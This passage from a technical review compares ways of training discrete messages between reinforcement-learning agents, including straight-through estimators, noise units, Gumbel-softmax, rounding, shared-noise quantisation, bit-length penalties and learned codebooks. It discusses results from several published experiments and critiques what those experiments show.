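Vanneste and colleagues used two families of tasks. In the matrix game, each agent gets a number, broadcasts one message, and then decides whether all the agents got the same number. The correct answer is yes in half the rounds. The score is the number of agents that answer correctly, so agents that always give the same answer score half the maximum on average.

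In the speaker-listener game, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target and a listener has to move to it. The score depends on the listener's distance from the target, so scores closer to zero are better. Vanneste and colleagues first trained the agents' actions with Q-learning, which did poorly on this game. They then switched to COMA, which compares each agent's action with the alternatives while holding the other agents' actions fixed. In both cases they trained the messages with gradients from the receiver.

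The table gives average scores over five runs, taken from the last tenth of training. "ST" means straight-through.

| Task | Plain ST | Noise unit | Gumbel-softmax | ST noise unit | ST Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, 3 agents, 4 values (maximum 3) | 2.999 | 2.924 | 2.685 | 2.944 | 2.906 |
| Matrix, 5 agents, 256 values (maximum 5) | 4.972 | 4.600 | 4.588 | 4.672 | 4.764 |
| Matrix with bit flips, 10 agents, 2 values (maximum 10) | 5.14 | 9.90 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
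| Speaker-listener, Q-learning | −32.2 | −22.3 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
| Speaker-listener, COMA | −23.5 | −13.1 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |
| Both agents speak and listen, COMA | −15.1 | −14.4 | −15.6 | −13.8 | −16.2 |
| One speaker, several listeners, COMA | −26.8 | −29.3 | −19.6 | −19.5 | −26.8 |

With five agents and 256 values, only plain straight-through effectively reached the maximum. It came close after about 5,000 training iterations. The other methods didn't start to improve until about 15,000 and took more than 60,000 to reach their best scores.

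The size of the signals explains most of the delay. With plain straight-through, the average signal stayed within 0.5 of zero, which is enough when only the sign matters. With the noisy methods, scores began to rise only once the signals started to grow, and the average distance from zero eventually reached about 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and every signal in an eight-bit message is 0.5 away from zero, the noise leaves all eight on the correct side of zero only about 2% of the time, so the receiver has little to learn from until the signals get larger.

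This task is a weaker test of long messages than it appears. Identifying one of 256 values takes eight bits, but the agents only have to detect whether their values differ. Suppose that when the values are not all the same, they are drawn independently at random, and each agent sends a single bit that is 1 for half of the possible values. All five bits would then match by chance in one of every 16 such rounds, and the average score would still be 4.84. The noisy methods scored lower than that, so they fell short in reliability. The experiment doesn't show that any method used the whole byte.

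### Bit flips and redundant codes

In the third matrix game, the agents had three bits to distinguish two values, but half of the messages had one randomly chosen bit flipped in transit. A simple error-correcting code solves the game. If the sender uses 000 for one value and 111 for the other, the receiver can take a majority vote, because 000 can arrive only as 000, 100, 010 or 001. Any other pair of messages that differ in all three bits works equally well.

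Agents trained with each of the four noisy methods learned such codes and scored above 9.8 out of 10. Agents trained with plain straight-through gradients sent the same message for both values and scored 5.14, close to what they would get without communicating.

Vanneste and colleagues suggest that plain straight-through fails here because it does not explore. Its sender transmits the same bits for the same input until an update moves a signal across zero. A sender with noise often transmits the opposite bit while its signals are small, and the receiver's response to that bit then affects the gradient. Noise in training also resembles the bit flips, so it plausibly favours codes that survive them.

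That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate exploration, because plain straight-through and the straight-through noise unit also use different derivatives. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a crude straight-through estimator, whose derivative is a constant 1, from a more principled one based on the probability that the unit outputs a 1.

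For a threshold with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, the probability that the bit is 1 rises by about 0.20 per unit of signal at a signal of 0, but by only 0.002 at a signal of 6. The derivative used by the straight-through noise unit averages about 0.15 and 0.01 at those two points, so it falls off in roughly the same way. Plain straight-through uses a derivative of 1 at both points, so its updates can keep moving a signal that is already far from the threshold. Separating the effect of the noise from that of the derivative would require adding noise to plain straight-through while keeping its constant derivative.

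### Navigation tasks and the cost of noise after training

Plain straight-through was also the worst method in both versions of the basic speaker-listener game. With COMA, some of its runs reached the goal and others did not, which again fits a lack of exploration. When both agents spoke and listened, however, every method learned a working code, and plain straight-through learned fastest at the start. The final scores in that setting differed little compared with a standard deviation of about 3.

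The methods differed most clearly in the game with several listeners, where agents can score about −30 without communicating. The ordinary noise unit averaged −29.3, with a standard deviation of 12.6, because some runs did much better and others failed completely. The straight-through noise unit and the Gumbel-softmax both averaged about −19.5 with much less variation. Vanneste and colleagues don't explain why sending binary messages during training helped the noise unit but hurt the Gumbel-softmax in this game.

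In several of the other tasks, the two Gumbel methods did slightly worse than the two noise units. Vanneste and colleagues attribute this to the noise that the Gumbel methods keep after training. If a signal is 2 away from zero, Gumbel noise flips the bit 12% of the time, while a plain threshold never does. In the bit-flip game, these errors added to the channel's own and made some messages for one value look like messages for the other, which did not happen with the noise units.

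A designer can remove Gumbel noise after training, as Kharitonov and colleagues did. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), a system that converts human movement into symbols for a language model, also uses the noise only in training. The lower scores therefore partly result from how Vanneste and colleagues ran the Gumbel methods. Removing the noise wouldn't eliminate all the differences in score, because the Gumbel-softmax and its straight-through version use the same rule after training and still differed by seven points in the game with several listeners.

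### Did the straight-through noise unit never fail?

Vanneste and colleagues conclude that the straight-through noise unit is the best general choice because it was the only method that did not fail in any environment. That holds only if the results with COMA replace the earlier ones with Q-learning. With Q-learning, the straight-through noise unit averaged −30.0 in the speaker-listener game, with a large standard deviation of 9.4. Plain straight-through had a similar average, while the ordinary noise unit did much better at −22.3.

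The team's workshop paper from the year before, *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reported the same results for the matrix games and the Q-learning version but did not include the COMA experiments. It concluded more cautiously that no method was best everywhere, and it recommended both noise units and the straight-through Gumbel-softmax for general use. The evidence favoring the new method over the ordinary noise unit therefore comes mostly from the game with several listeners, which the researchers who proposed the method ran five times per method.

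The comparison was fair in that all the methods used the same network and settings, and a search had found that the best settings did not depend on the method. The broad pattern is more convincing than the ranking of the methods. Noise slowed learning when the link was perfect and the code was easy to find, but it helped when the agents had to search for a less obvious code or cope with errors. A designer with a reliable link could try plain straight-through first, because it learns quickly, and switch to a noisy method if some runs fail.

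### More recent evidence

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the five-way comparison in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiment is in *RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the navigation game in which both agents speak and listen, with four possible symbols and a one-step delay. Its main method avoids training the sender through the channel. First, a teacher network that sees everything estimates the value of each action, and a program uses these values to group the situations that should share a symbol. The sender learns this code and then stays fixed while the receivers learn to use it.

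Communication with this fixed code improved the team's score by 9.8 points. When the sender instead learned its own code through the discrete channel, with the same teacher, the team lost 5.0 of those points. It lost 5.1 when the sender started with the good code but kept learning alongside the receivers. Both losses occurred in all ten runs.

Sun and colleagues consider the losses consistent with biased gradients through the discrete channel. The bias is a plausible cause, but receivers also learn less easily from a sender whose code keeps changing, and the experiment can't separate the two. It does show that joint training can hurt performance even with only four symbols.

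A second version of Sun and colleagues' system does train the sender through the channel, using a straight-through estimator and no noise. It also computes the action values the receiver would produce if it could read the sender's internal vector, and trains the symbols to produce similar values. In a game where three agents with limited vision had to catch a prey animal together, this version succeeded in 96.0% of rounds, compared with 53.2% for the same system without a channel. Straight-through training without noise can work well when the sender has this kind of additional guidance, although they did not test whether noise would also help.

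*Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extends a method that keeps the noise but removes the bias. The sender adds random noise to its signal before rounding it, and the receiver, which has the same random numbers, subtracts the noise.

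## Rounded vectors: messages between continuous and discrete

A threshold rounds every number in a message to one of two levels. A designer can also choose ten levels, or a thousand, and the more levels there are, the closer the message stays to the original vector. This rounding is called quantisation, or uniform quantisation if the levels are evenly spaced.

### Two separate controls

Suppose every number *r* in the vector lies between 0 and 1, and the designer wants *v* levels. Each level then covers an interval of width δ = 1/*v*. The sender transmits a whole number *q*, and the receiver turns it back into an approximation of *r*:

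$$q = \left\lfloor \frac{r}{\delta} \right\rfloor, \qquad \hat{r} = \delta q$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With ten levels, the vector (0.31, 0.88, 0.07) becomes the message (3, 8, 0), and the receiver works with (0.3, 0.8, 0.0).

The designer can change the number of levels *v* and the vector length *d* independently, and the channel allows *v*ᵈ messages. Ten numbers at two levels allow 1,024 messages. Either doubling the length to 20 or squaring the number of levels to four raises this to about a million.

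Rounding to more levels still blocks the gradient, as a threshold does. A designer can get around this either by training with unrounded vectors and rounding only afterwards, or by rounding throughout training and using a straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding step as if its derivative were 1.

### Four games with three kinds of message

Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov proposed rounding as a replacement for the Gumbel-softmax in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, and compared both with continuous vectors in four games:

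- **Objects:** the receiver picks out one of up to 10,000 artificial objects, each with four attributes that take ten values.
- **Images:** it picks out one of up to 100 photographs.
- **Sentences:** it picks out one of up to 77 questions that customers sent to a bank.
- **Intents:** the sender sees a customer's question, and the receiver has to choose which of 77 purposes it has, such as reporting a lost card.

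Each game was run with two kinds of channel. On the instant channel, the sender transmitted a single word. On the recurrent channel, it wrote six words in sequence, which the receiver read one at a time. A continuous word was a vector of 100 numbers. A rounded word was the same vector with each number rounded to one of ten levels, except in the recurrent version of the intents game, where the vector had only ten numbers. A Gumbel-softmax word was one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 to 100 symbols, with the size tuned for each game.

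The table shows accuracy with the largest number of candidates, averaged over three runs. The agents had not seen the test targets as targets during training, and the vectors were rounded only after training.

| Game | Channel | Continuous | Rounded | Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (10,000 candidates) | Instant | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.008 |
| | Recurrent | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.152 |
| Images (100) | Instant | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.132 |
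| | Recurrent | 0.675 | 0.673 | 0.033 |
| Sentences (77) | Instant | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.035 |
| | Recurrent | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.068 |
| Intents (77) | Instant | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.258 |
| | Recurrent | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.460 |

Rounding barely lowered the scores. This is unsurprising with ten levels, because if the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rounding error has only a hundredth of their variance. The low scores on the recurrent image game are the same for continuous and rounded vectors, so they must come from the recurrent networks.

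### Was the Gumbel-softmax too narrow or too hard to train?

The three kinds of message had very different capacities. A rounded word of 100 numbers, each with ten possible levels, allows 10¹⁰⁰ messages, while a single symbol allows at most 100. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) criticises another such comparison on the grounds that a gap between channels of unequal or unknown capacity may only mean that one was too narrow.

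In the instant version of the objects game, that criticism is right about the agents' accuracy with 10,000 candidates. Each symbol can lead the receiver to only one object, so 100 symbols can identify at most 100 of the candidates, or 1%, and the agents came close to that limit with 0.8%. But with only 100 candidates, a code that divided the objects evenly among the symbols would allow an accuracy of about 63%, and the agents reached 18%.

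The recurrent channel gives clearer evidence. Six symbols from a vocabulary of ten allow a million messages, a hundred for every object, but accuracy was only 15%. The sender used 948 different messages for the 1,000 test targets. If it spread its messages evenly, a receiver that knew a code this varied could find the right object among 10,000 roughly 60% of the time. Much of the shortfall therefore probably came from the agents not learning to use the messages available to them. The three runs also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points, which *Emergent Quantized Communication* attributes to the difficulty of training recurrent networks with discrete messages.

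The intents game supports the same conclusion. The instant channel's vocabulary of 100 symbols was large enough to give each of the 77 purposes its own symbol, but the sender used only 20. Twenty symbols can identify at most 20 purposes, which is 26% if all of them are equally common. The agents scored 25.8%, so they used those 20 symbols almost perfectly. Rounded words of ten binary digits reached 91% in this game with only 1,024 possible messages, while the recurrent Gumbel-softmax reached 46% with a million.

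These results are strong evidence that the Gumbel-softmax failed mainly because it was hard to train. The researchers had searched extensively for its best vocabulary size and message length but tuned the rounded messages very little, so insufficient tuning doesn't explain the gap either. Still, Havrylov and Titov's agents did well with Gumbel-softmax sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000, so the failure may be specific to these networks and training settings.

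Referential games also favour long vectors because they allow a shortcut that has little to do with language. If both agents encode objects in the same way, the sender can transmit its encoding unchanged, and the receiver only has to find the candidate whose encoding matches. Rounding makes the copy slightly less exact. This shortcut isn't available in the intents game, where the sender sees a question and the receiver sees labels, so it is more impressive that rounded and continuous messages score almost the same there.

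Making a short word longer helped more than adding levels to it. In the objects game, words of 50 numbers gave the best possible accuracy even at two levels if the agents also trained with rounding. If rounding came only after training, they needed more than four levels to reach that accuracy. Fifty binary digits are still far more than the 13.3 bits needed to name one of 10,000 objects.

### Why straight-through training helped in one game and hurt in another

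In the main experiments, rounding messages throughout training, with straight-through gradients, made almost no difference to the results for rounded messages. With the largest number of candidates, accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point.

The researchers found that the straight-through version of the Gumbel-softmax reduced performance, so they did not use it. Havrylov and Titov, by contrast, found that sending real one-hot symbols during training avoided a drop of up to 20% afterwards. The switch from relaxed to discrete symbols is unlikely to have caused most of the low scores in the table, because the straight-through version involves no such switch and did worse.

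Vocabulary size is one plausible explanation. A relaxed symbol gives the receiver extra information during training, which can help the agents start learning. Havrylov and Titov's sender had 10,000 symbols and up to 14 positions, so its discrete messages could already carry a lot of information. A sender with six positions and ten symbols has far fewer possible messages, which is especially limiting when the receiver has to distinguish the target from thousands of other objects. Losing the extra information could then hurt performance more than the mismatch between training and testing does.

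Straight-through gradients may have worked so well with rounded vectors because rounding moves a message only a short distance. The estimator uses the slope of the loss at the rounded message in place of the slope at the original. With ten levels, no entry moves by more than 0.1, so the two slopes should be similar. By contrast, turning the relaxed symbol (0.265, 0.654, 0.081) into (0, 1, 0) moves its entries by up to 0.35. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation by varying the vocabulary and the number of levels within a single game.

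### Shared noise and an unbiased gradient

Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, found a way to round messages without biasing the gradient. For a number *z* and intervals of width δ, the method works like this:

1. Both agents obtain the same random number ε, drawn uniformly from between −δ/2 and δ/2.
2. The sender adds it to *z* and transmits the number of the interval in which the sum falls, *m* = ⌊(*z* + ε)/δ⌋.
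3. The receiver takes the centre of that interval, (*m* + ½)δ, and subtracts ε. The result is its reconstruction *ẑ*.

Suppose *z* = 0.37, the width is 0.25 and the noise is 0.05. Adding the noise to *z* gives 0.42, and 0.42/0.25 = 1.68, which the sender rounds down to 1 and transmits. The centre of interval 1 is 0.375. Subtracting the noise from this gives a reconstruction of 0.325, which is 0.045 too low.

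The error in a single round can be larger than with ordinary rounding, which would have given 0.375. The advantage is that the error, *e* = *ẑ* − *z*, does not depend on *z*. To see why, write out the reconstruction:

$$e = \left(m + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\delta - \varepsilon - z = \left(m + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\delta - (z + \varepsilon)$$

The error is therefore the difference between the noisy number *z* + ε and the centre of its interval. Because the noise is uniform, *z* + ε is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of length δ around *z*. In the example, that stretch runs from 0.245 to 0.495, so it covers the last 0.005 of interval 0 and all but the last 0.005 of interval 1. Together, these two pieces include every position within an interval exactly once. The same is true wherever the stretch begins, because its length equals the width of an interval. The position within the interval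 is therefore uniformly distributed whatever *z* is, so the error is uniformly distributed between −δ/2 and δ/2.

For the rest of the system, the discrete channel then behaves like a continuous one that adds independent noise. If *L* is the loss as a function of the reconstruction, the expected loss and its derivative are

$$J(z) = E\big[L(z + e)\big], \qquad \frac{dJ}{dz} = E\big[L'(z + e)\big] = E\big[L'(\hat{z})\big]$$

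The second step is valid because the distribution of *e* does not depend on *z*. Backpropagation can therefore pass the slope at *ẑ* back to the sender unchanged, as if *ẑ* had a derivative of 1 with respect to *z*, and the average of these slopes over many rounds is the true gradient.

For any one value of the noise, the reconstruction is a step function of *z*, so a tiny change in *z* usually has no effect. But the steps occur at different places for different noise values, so averaging over the noise smooths them out. If the loss is *ẑ*², for example, the slope 2*ẑ* averages 0.74 when *z* = 0.37, which is exactly 2*z*. Ordinary rounding to the centre of the interval, with a straight-through estimator, would give a slope of 0.75 for every *z* between 0.25 and 0.5.

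The receiver has to subtract exactly the noise that the sender added. The noise doesn't depend on the message, so instead of transmitting it, the agents can run the same pseudorandom number generator from the same starting value, or seed. If the generators lose synchronisation, the error can be up to three times as large, and its distribution depends on *z* again. Kapoor and colleagues list the need for synchronised random numbers as an important practical limit.

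### Tests on a grid, with and without a noisy link

Freed and colleagues tested the method with pairs of agents on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step, each agent sent ten numbers, each with 16 possible levels, for a total of 40 bits. In one task, each agent could see its own position and the other agent's goal but not its own goal, so the two had to direct each other. Agents with shared noise learned almost as fast as agents that exchanged real-valued vectors, and far faster than agents that learned 40-bit messages from reward.

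In the second task, an agent could see a goal only from the goal's own cell or a neighbouring one. Shared noise again did better than both learning from reward and no communication. But agents with real-valued messages found a better strategy, and Freed and colleagues suspect that 16 levels were too coarse.

They also varied the message length and the number of levels in the first task. Ten numbers at 4, 8 or 16 levels did about as well as real values. Ten numbers at two levels did slightly worse, as did five numbers at two levels, although identifying one of 100 cells takes 6.6 bits. Two bits were far too few. Five bits almost sufficed, perhaps partly because the agent gets a new message with fresh noise at every step, so errors in its direction can partly cancel along the way.

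If a link corrupts some messages more often than others, the receiver's error depends on *z* again, in an unknown way. Freed and colleagues therefore had both agents renumber the messages at random, using a shared permutation. A corrupted message is then equally likely to decode to any of the other messages, so the link's errors no longer depend on what the sender meant to transmit. The researchers also placed *z* on a circle, because the possible errors near the ends of a line differ from those in the middle.

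When the link flipped 10% of zeros and 5% of ones in the first task, agents using this method learned more slowly and ended with worse results, while agents trained from reward failed completely. In the second task, agents did not learn reliably with either method, even with much less noise.

### Charging for message length

So far every message has had a fixed length, whether or not the sender has much to transmit. *Discrete Communication Learning via Backpropagation on Bandwidth-Limited Communication Networks* (Freed, 2020) added a way to encourage short messages. On a supervised learning task, the method reached comparable accuracy with up to 34 times fewer bits than 32-bit messages. This version required numbers between 0 and 1. Kapoor and colleagues extended it to numbers of any size, positive or negative, and penalized the sender for large ones.

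Their penalty starts from the length of a whole number written in binary. There are 2|*m*| + 1 whole numbers from −|*m*| to |*m*|, so about log₂(2|*m*| + 1) bits are enough to specify *m*. That length has no useful derivative, because *m* is discrete. But the average size of *m* is about |*z*|/δ, and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. This gives an approximate upper limit on the average length that does have a derivative:

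$$\text{cost}(z) = \log_2\left(\frac{2|z|}{\delta} + 1\right)$$

A number at zero takes no bits, because the sender can stay silent. A number one interval from zero takes about 1.6 bits, and a number eight intervals from zero takes about 4.1. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times the total number of bits, where the designer chooses λ.

The penalty lets the sender adjust the precision of its messages even though the width of the intervals is fixed. If the sender doubles all its numbers, the values for two different situations move twice as far apart relative to the rounding error, so the receiver can tell them apart more reliably. Doubling adds about one bit to each large number, so the sender has a reason to do it only when the distinction matters for the task.

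Kapoor and colleagues studied the resulting code in a simple game on an 8 × 8 grid. A speaker saw where the goal was, and a listener had to reach it while seeing only its own position. The goal was always in one of six cells, with probabilities of 51.5%, 25.8%, 12.9%, 6.4%, 3.1% and 0.3%. The listener succeeded every time, and the speaker used shorter messages for more frequent goals, averaging 0.25 bits for the most common goal and 15.98 for the rarest. An average below one bit is possible because silence uses no bits and the listener can learn what it means.

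The learned code averaged 4.75 bits per message, longer than a plain numbering of the six goals, which would take three bits. The entropy of the goals is only 1.81 bits, and a simple variable-length code, with one bit for the most common goal, two for the next and so on, would average about 1.84. Kapoor and colleagues describe the learned code as near-optimal and point out that a fixed-length code for all 64 cells would take six bits, but the learned code resembles an efficient one only in its ordering of long and short messages.

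They give three reasons for the excess. Training minimises an upper limit on the length rather than the length itself. The penalty on a message also depends on the size of its numbers, whereas an ideal code would depend only on how often each goal occurs. The agents met the rarest goal in only 52 rounds, compared with more than 25,000 for the most common, so they had little chance to shorten its message.

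The choice of cells may also have made the code look better adapted to frequency than it was. The most common goal was the corner (0, 0), and the speaker received the goal's raw coordinates as input. A network can easily map zeros to an output near zero, which is the smallest message. Moving the most common goal elsewhere would show how much of the reduction in message size came from this.

The weight λ has to be chosen carefully. With a tiny weight, the agents used about 110 bits per round, and raising it to 0.0005 reduced this to 90 without lowering the success rate. The agents developed the code described above with a weight of 0.004. At 0.008, the success rate fell to about 55%, hardly better than the rate from always walking to the most common goal.

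### Savings in larger systems

Kapoor and colleagues also added the method to four existing systems whose agents normally communicate in 32-bit numbers. IC3Net learns when an agent should speak, TarMAC learns which messages each agent should attend to, and GA-Comm and MAGIC learn which agents should exchange messages. They tested the systems on a traffic junction, a predator-prey game and simulated football, each in two versions, with five runs per system. In the table, a change in success is considered clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

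| System | Reduction in bits | Clear changes in success, out of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 10 to 47 times | Two increases |
| TarMAC | 9 to 17 times | One decrease |
| GA-Comm | 10 to 15 times | None |
| MAGIC | 10 to 19 times | None |

The savings are large and consistent, but the effect on success is much less certain because many of the intervals are very wide. For IC3Net at the easier traffic junction, for example, the interval runs from a 38% fall to a 19% rise. The most striking gain, a 467% increase for IC3Net in one of the football tests, lies outside its own reported interval of 12% to 428%, so it deserves little weight.

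A fifth system, a general-purpose transformer with no components designed for communication, reduced the number of bits it sent far more. At the easier traffic junction, it used about 45,000 times fewer bits with no measurable loss of success. Replacing every 32-bit number with a single bit would reduce the total only 32-fold, so these agents must have been silent nearly all the time. Kapoor and colleagues chose their tasks because they expected agents to do badly without communication, but this result suggests that the traffic task needs very little of it. In the harder predator-prey game, the system used about 7,600 times fewer bits, but its success rate fell by 9.7%.

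They also compared shared noise with rounding to a fixed 4, 8 or 16 bits per number, trained with a straight-through estimator. In the harder predator-prey game, MAGIC succeeded more than twice as often with shared noise as with any of the fixed-bit versions. For TarMAC at the harder traffic junction, the 4-bit and 16-bit versions did slightly but clearly better than shared noise. Most of the other differences were too uncertain to show which method was better.

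MAGIC's result contrasts with that of *Emergent Quantized Communication*, where straight-through rounding did no harm in the games. The bias in the straight-through gradient may matter more when agents learn from sparse rewards and exchange several rounds of messages, since errors can build up. But the shared-noise version differs from the fixed one in its noise, length penalty and gradient, so the comparison can't show that the unbiased gradient caused the difference in results.

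### Discrete messages that nobody can read

A rounded vector meets the formal definition of a discrete message, because the sender chooses from a finite set, but rounding doesn't make it easier to interpret. One argument for symbols was that a researcher can list all the possible messages and try each one, as Kharitonov and colleagues did with 100 messages. A researcher can't do this with rounded vectors when there are 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

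Rounding also doesn't give the separate entries a meaning. A row of digits such as 3, 8, 0 is still the original vector, with fewer decimal places. A sender could mix colour and shape across all 100 numbers, and the receiver could learn to unmix them and choose just as accurately. The training loss would be the same as for a code with separate entries for each property, so training doesn't favour separate entries.

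Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, measured how well agents' words match human concepts. Their sender described a group of objects that shared one or more properties, such as all the red triangles, and the receiver had to find the objects that fitted the description. Each rounded word had five or six binary digits, so there were only 32 or 64 possible words. An algorithm then paired each word with at most one concept, choosing the pairs that accounted for as many of the words in the messages as possible. A score of 1 would mean that every word had its own concept.

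| Objects | Properties in common | Accuracy, rounded | Accuracy, Gumbel-softmax | Match, rounded | Match, Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 1 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Coloured shapes | 4 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Artificial objects | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Artificial objects | 4 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Rounding was more accurate than the Gumbel-softmax in all four settings, but its words matched human concepts better in only two. In the hardest setting, rounding was 14 points more accurate, but the two codes were about equally hard to interpret. The Gumbel-softmax had no word for 28% of the concepts. The rounded code had enough words for every concept, but its words usually referred to concepts other than the ones the algorithm had paired them with.

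In their later experiments, Carmeli and colleagues used images of coloured shapes to test how consistently each word stood for a single concept, wherever it appeared in the message. On a scale where 1 is perfect, rounded messages scored 0.11 and Gumbel-softmax messages 0.06. Messages built from a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors, scored 0.84 when the agents had first trained on one concept at a time, but only 0.09 without that training.

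## Discrete symbols with learned vectors: codebooks and prototypes

The one-hot vectors for three symbols are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any two of them are √2 apart, and the same holds in a vocabulary of any size. If the symbols stand for "cat", "dog" and "truck", the vector for "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "truck". Noise in the channel is therefore as likely to change "cat" to "truck" as to "dog".

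Language researchers had the same problem with words and replaced one-hot vectors with embeddings, which are learned vectors that lie close together for words with similar meanings. A sender can similarly use a learned vector for each item while still choosing from a finite list. Researchers call these vectors tokens, prototypes or codebook entries.

Receivers of one-hot messages usually learn an embedding for each symbol anyway, so it makes little difference whether the sender or the receiver looks up the vector, unless noise alters the message or someone wants to send a vector that isn't in the codebook. Learned vectors also let the designer choose message length and vocabulary size separately.

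### Choosing a row from a learned matrix

In 2021, Tucker, Li and colleagues, in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, added a matrix *T* to the usual Gumbel-softmax sender. The matrix has one row for each symbol, and the numbers in a row are that symbol's vector. The sender first draws a symbol as a one-hot vector *D*, then multiplies it by the matrix:

$$m = D\,T$$

Suppose the rows are (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). If the sender draws the second symbol, *D* is (0, 1, 0) and the message is (0.8, 0.2).

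In the backward pass, let *v* = ∂*L*/∂*m* be the slope of the loss with respect to the message. Only the row that the sender used gets an update, because *D* multiplied all the others by zero. The symbols' scores get their gradient from the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which starts from the slope for each entry of *D*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_k} = v \cdot T_k$$

If *v* is (−1, 0), a larger first entry would lower the loss. The slopes for the three symbols are then −0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. The first two symbols have similar vectors, so they get similar slopes, although the sender used only one of them.

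### Snapping to the nearest codebook entry

Vector quantisation needs no scores. The sender's network outputs a vector *z*, and the program replaces it with the nearest vector in a codebook *e*₁, …, *e*_K:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert, \qquad m = e_k$$

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the usual way to train such a system, for an autoencoder called the VQ-VAE. Choosing the nearest entry blocks the gradient, as argmax does, so the method uses a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at *e*ₖ to *z*.

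This copy bypasses the codebook, so the task loss can't move the entries. Two more terms are necessary:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lVert \text{stop}(z) - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert z - \text{stop}(e_k) \rVert^2$$

As before, stop(·) makes the software treat its input as a constant. Each term trains a different part of the system:

- The task loss trains the receiver and, through the copied gradient, the sender.
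- The middle term trains only the codebook. It pulls the chosen entry towards the sender's output, so an entry drifts to the average of the outputs that select it.
- The last term, the commitment loss, trains only the sender. It stops the outputs from growing faster than the entries can follow.

Suppose *z* = (0.9, 0.2) and the nearest entry is (1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the middle term moves the entry to (0.98, 0.04). The commitment loss pulls *z* toward the entry, a quarter as strongly if β = 0.25. Van den Oord and colleagues used this value, though their results hardly varied for β between 0.1 and 2. The commitment loss probably also makes the copied gradient more accurate, since it keeps *z* close to the vector that replaces it.

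A codebook entry that is never the nearest to the sender's output gets no updates and can stay unused permanently. The method also chooses symbols deterministically, so the sender doesn't explore unless the designer adds noise.

Van den Oord and colleagues first tried a relaxation that gradually hardened into discrete codes, but it failed because the decoder learned to undo the relaxation. The same problem occurs with the Gumbel-softmax at high temperatures. With vector quantisation, their model of small photographs scored 4.67 bits per colour value, where lower is better. A comparable continuous model scored 4.51, and an earlier discrete method scored 5.14.

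### When one-hot vectors are the best choice

Tucker and colleagues worked out when one-hot vectors are a good choice on a noisy channel. In their model, each entry in a message lies between 0 and 1, the channel adds Gaussian noise, and the receiver guesses which symbol the sender chose. They assumed that a message has as many entries as there are symbols, that all symbols are equally common, and that all mistakes are equally bad. The best vectors are then those with the largest total squared distance between them. One-hot vectors are a local optimum, meaning that no small change to them is an improvement.

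Other codes of the same length can place symbols further apart than one-hot vectors do. With four symbols, every pair of one-hot vectors has a squared distance of 2. Among the vectors (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1), two pairs have a squared distance of 2 and the other four have a squared distance of 3.

The case for one-hot vectors gets weaker when some symbols are more common than others. Suppose two symbols each occur 49.9% of the time, a third occurs 0.2% of the time, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With one-hot vectors, the two common symbols are 1.41 apart, and the receiver guesses correctly about 92% of the time. Moving them to the opposite corners (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) puts them 1.73 apart and raises accuracy to 96%. The rare symbol can go halfway between them, because mistakes about it hardly affect overall accuracy.

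Penalizing some confusions between symbols more than others has a similar effect. If confusing two of the three symbols carries no penalty, those two can share one vector that is far from the third symbol's vector. In a simulation, this raised the average reward from 0.91 to 0.96.

### Navigation with learned vectors

Tucker and colleagues then tested trained agents in navigation tasks much like the speaker-listener game described earlier. The table gives median scores over five runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

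| Landmarks | Numbers per message | Noise (σ) | Learned vectors | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, equally likely | 9 | 0.9 | −124 | −201 |
| Three, with chances of 49%, 49% and 2% | 9 | 0.9 | −100 | −136 |
| Nine, in three clusters | 3 | 0 | −60 | −96 |
| Nine, in three clusters | 9 | 0 | −65 | −66 |
| Nine, in three clusters | 9 | 0.5 | −100 | −132 |

With three equally likely landmarks, the one-hot agents scored about as well as a receiver that never left its starting point, 200 units from every landmark. The learned vectors spread into distant corners of the nine-dimensional space. For example, if a code repeats each digit of a three-digit one-hot vector three times, giving 111000000, 000111000 and 000000111, the squared distance between any two vectors is 6, compared with 2 for one-hot vectors. The comparison favours the learned vectors somewhat, because their senders chose from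 only three symbols while the one-hot senders chose from nine.

With nine landmarks and three numbers per message, a one-hot sender has only three symbols, so it can identify only a cluster of landmarks. The learned vectors gave each landmark its own symbol. When the one-hot messages were long enough for nine symbols, the two methods did equally well without noise, as expected.

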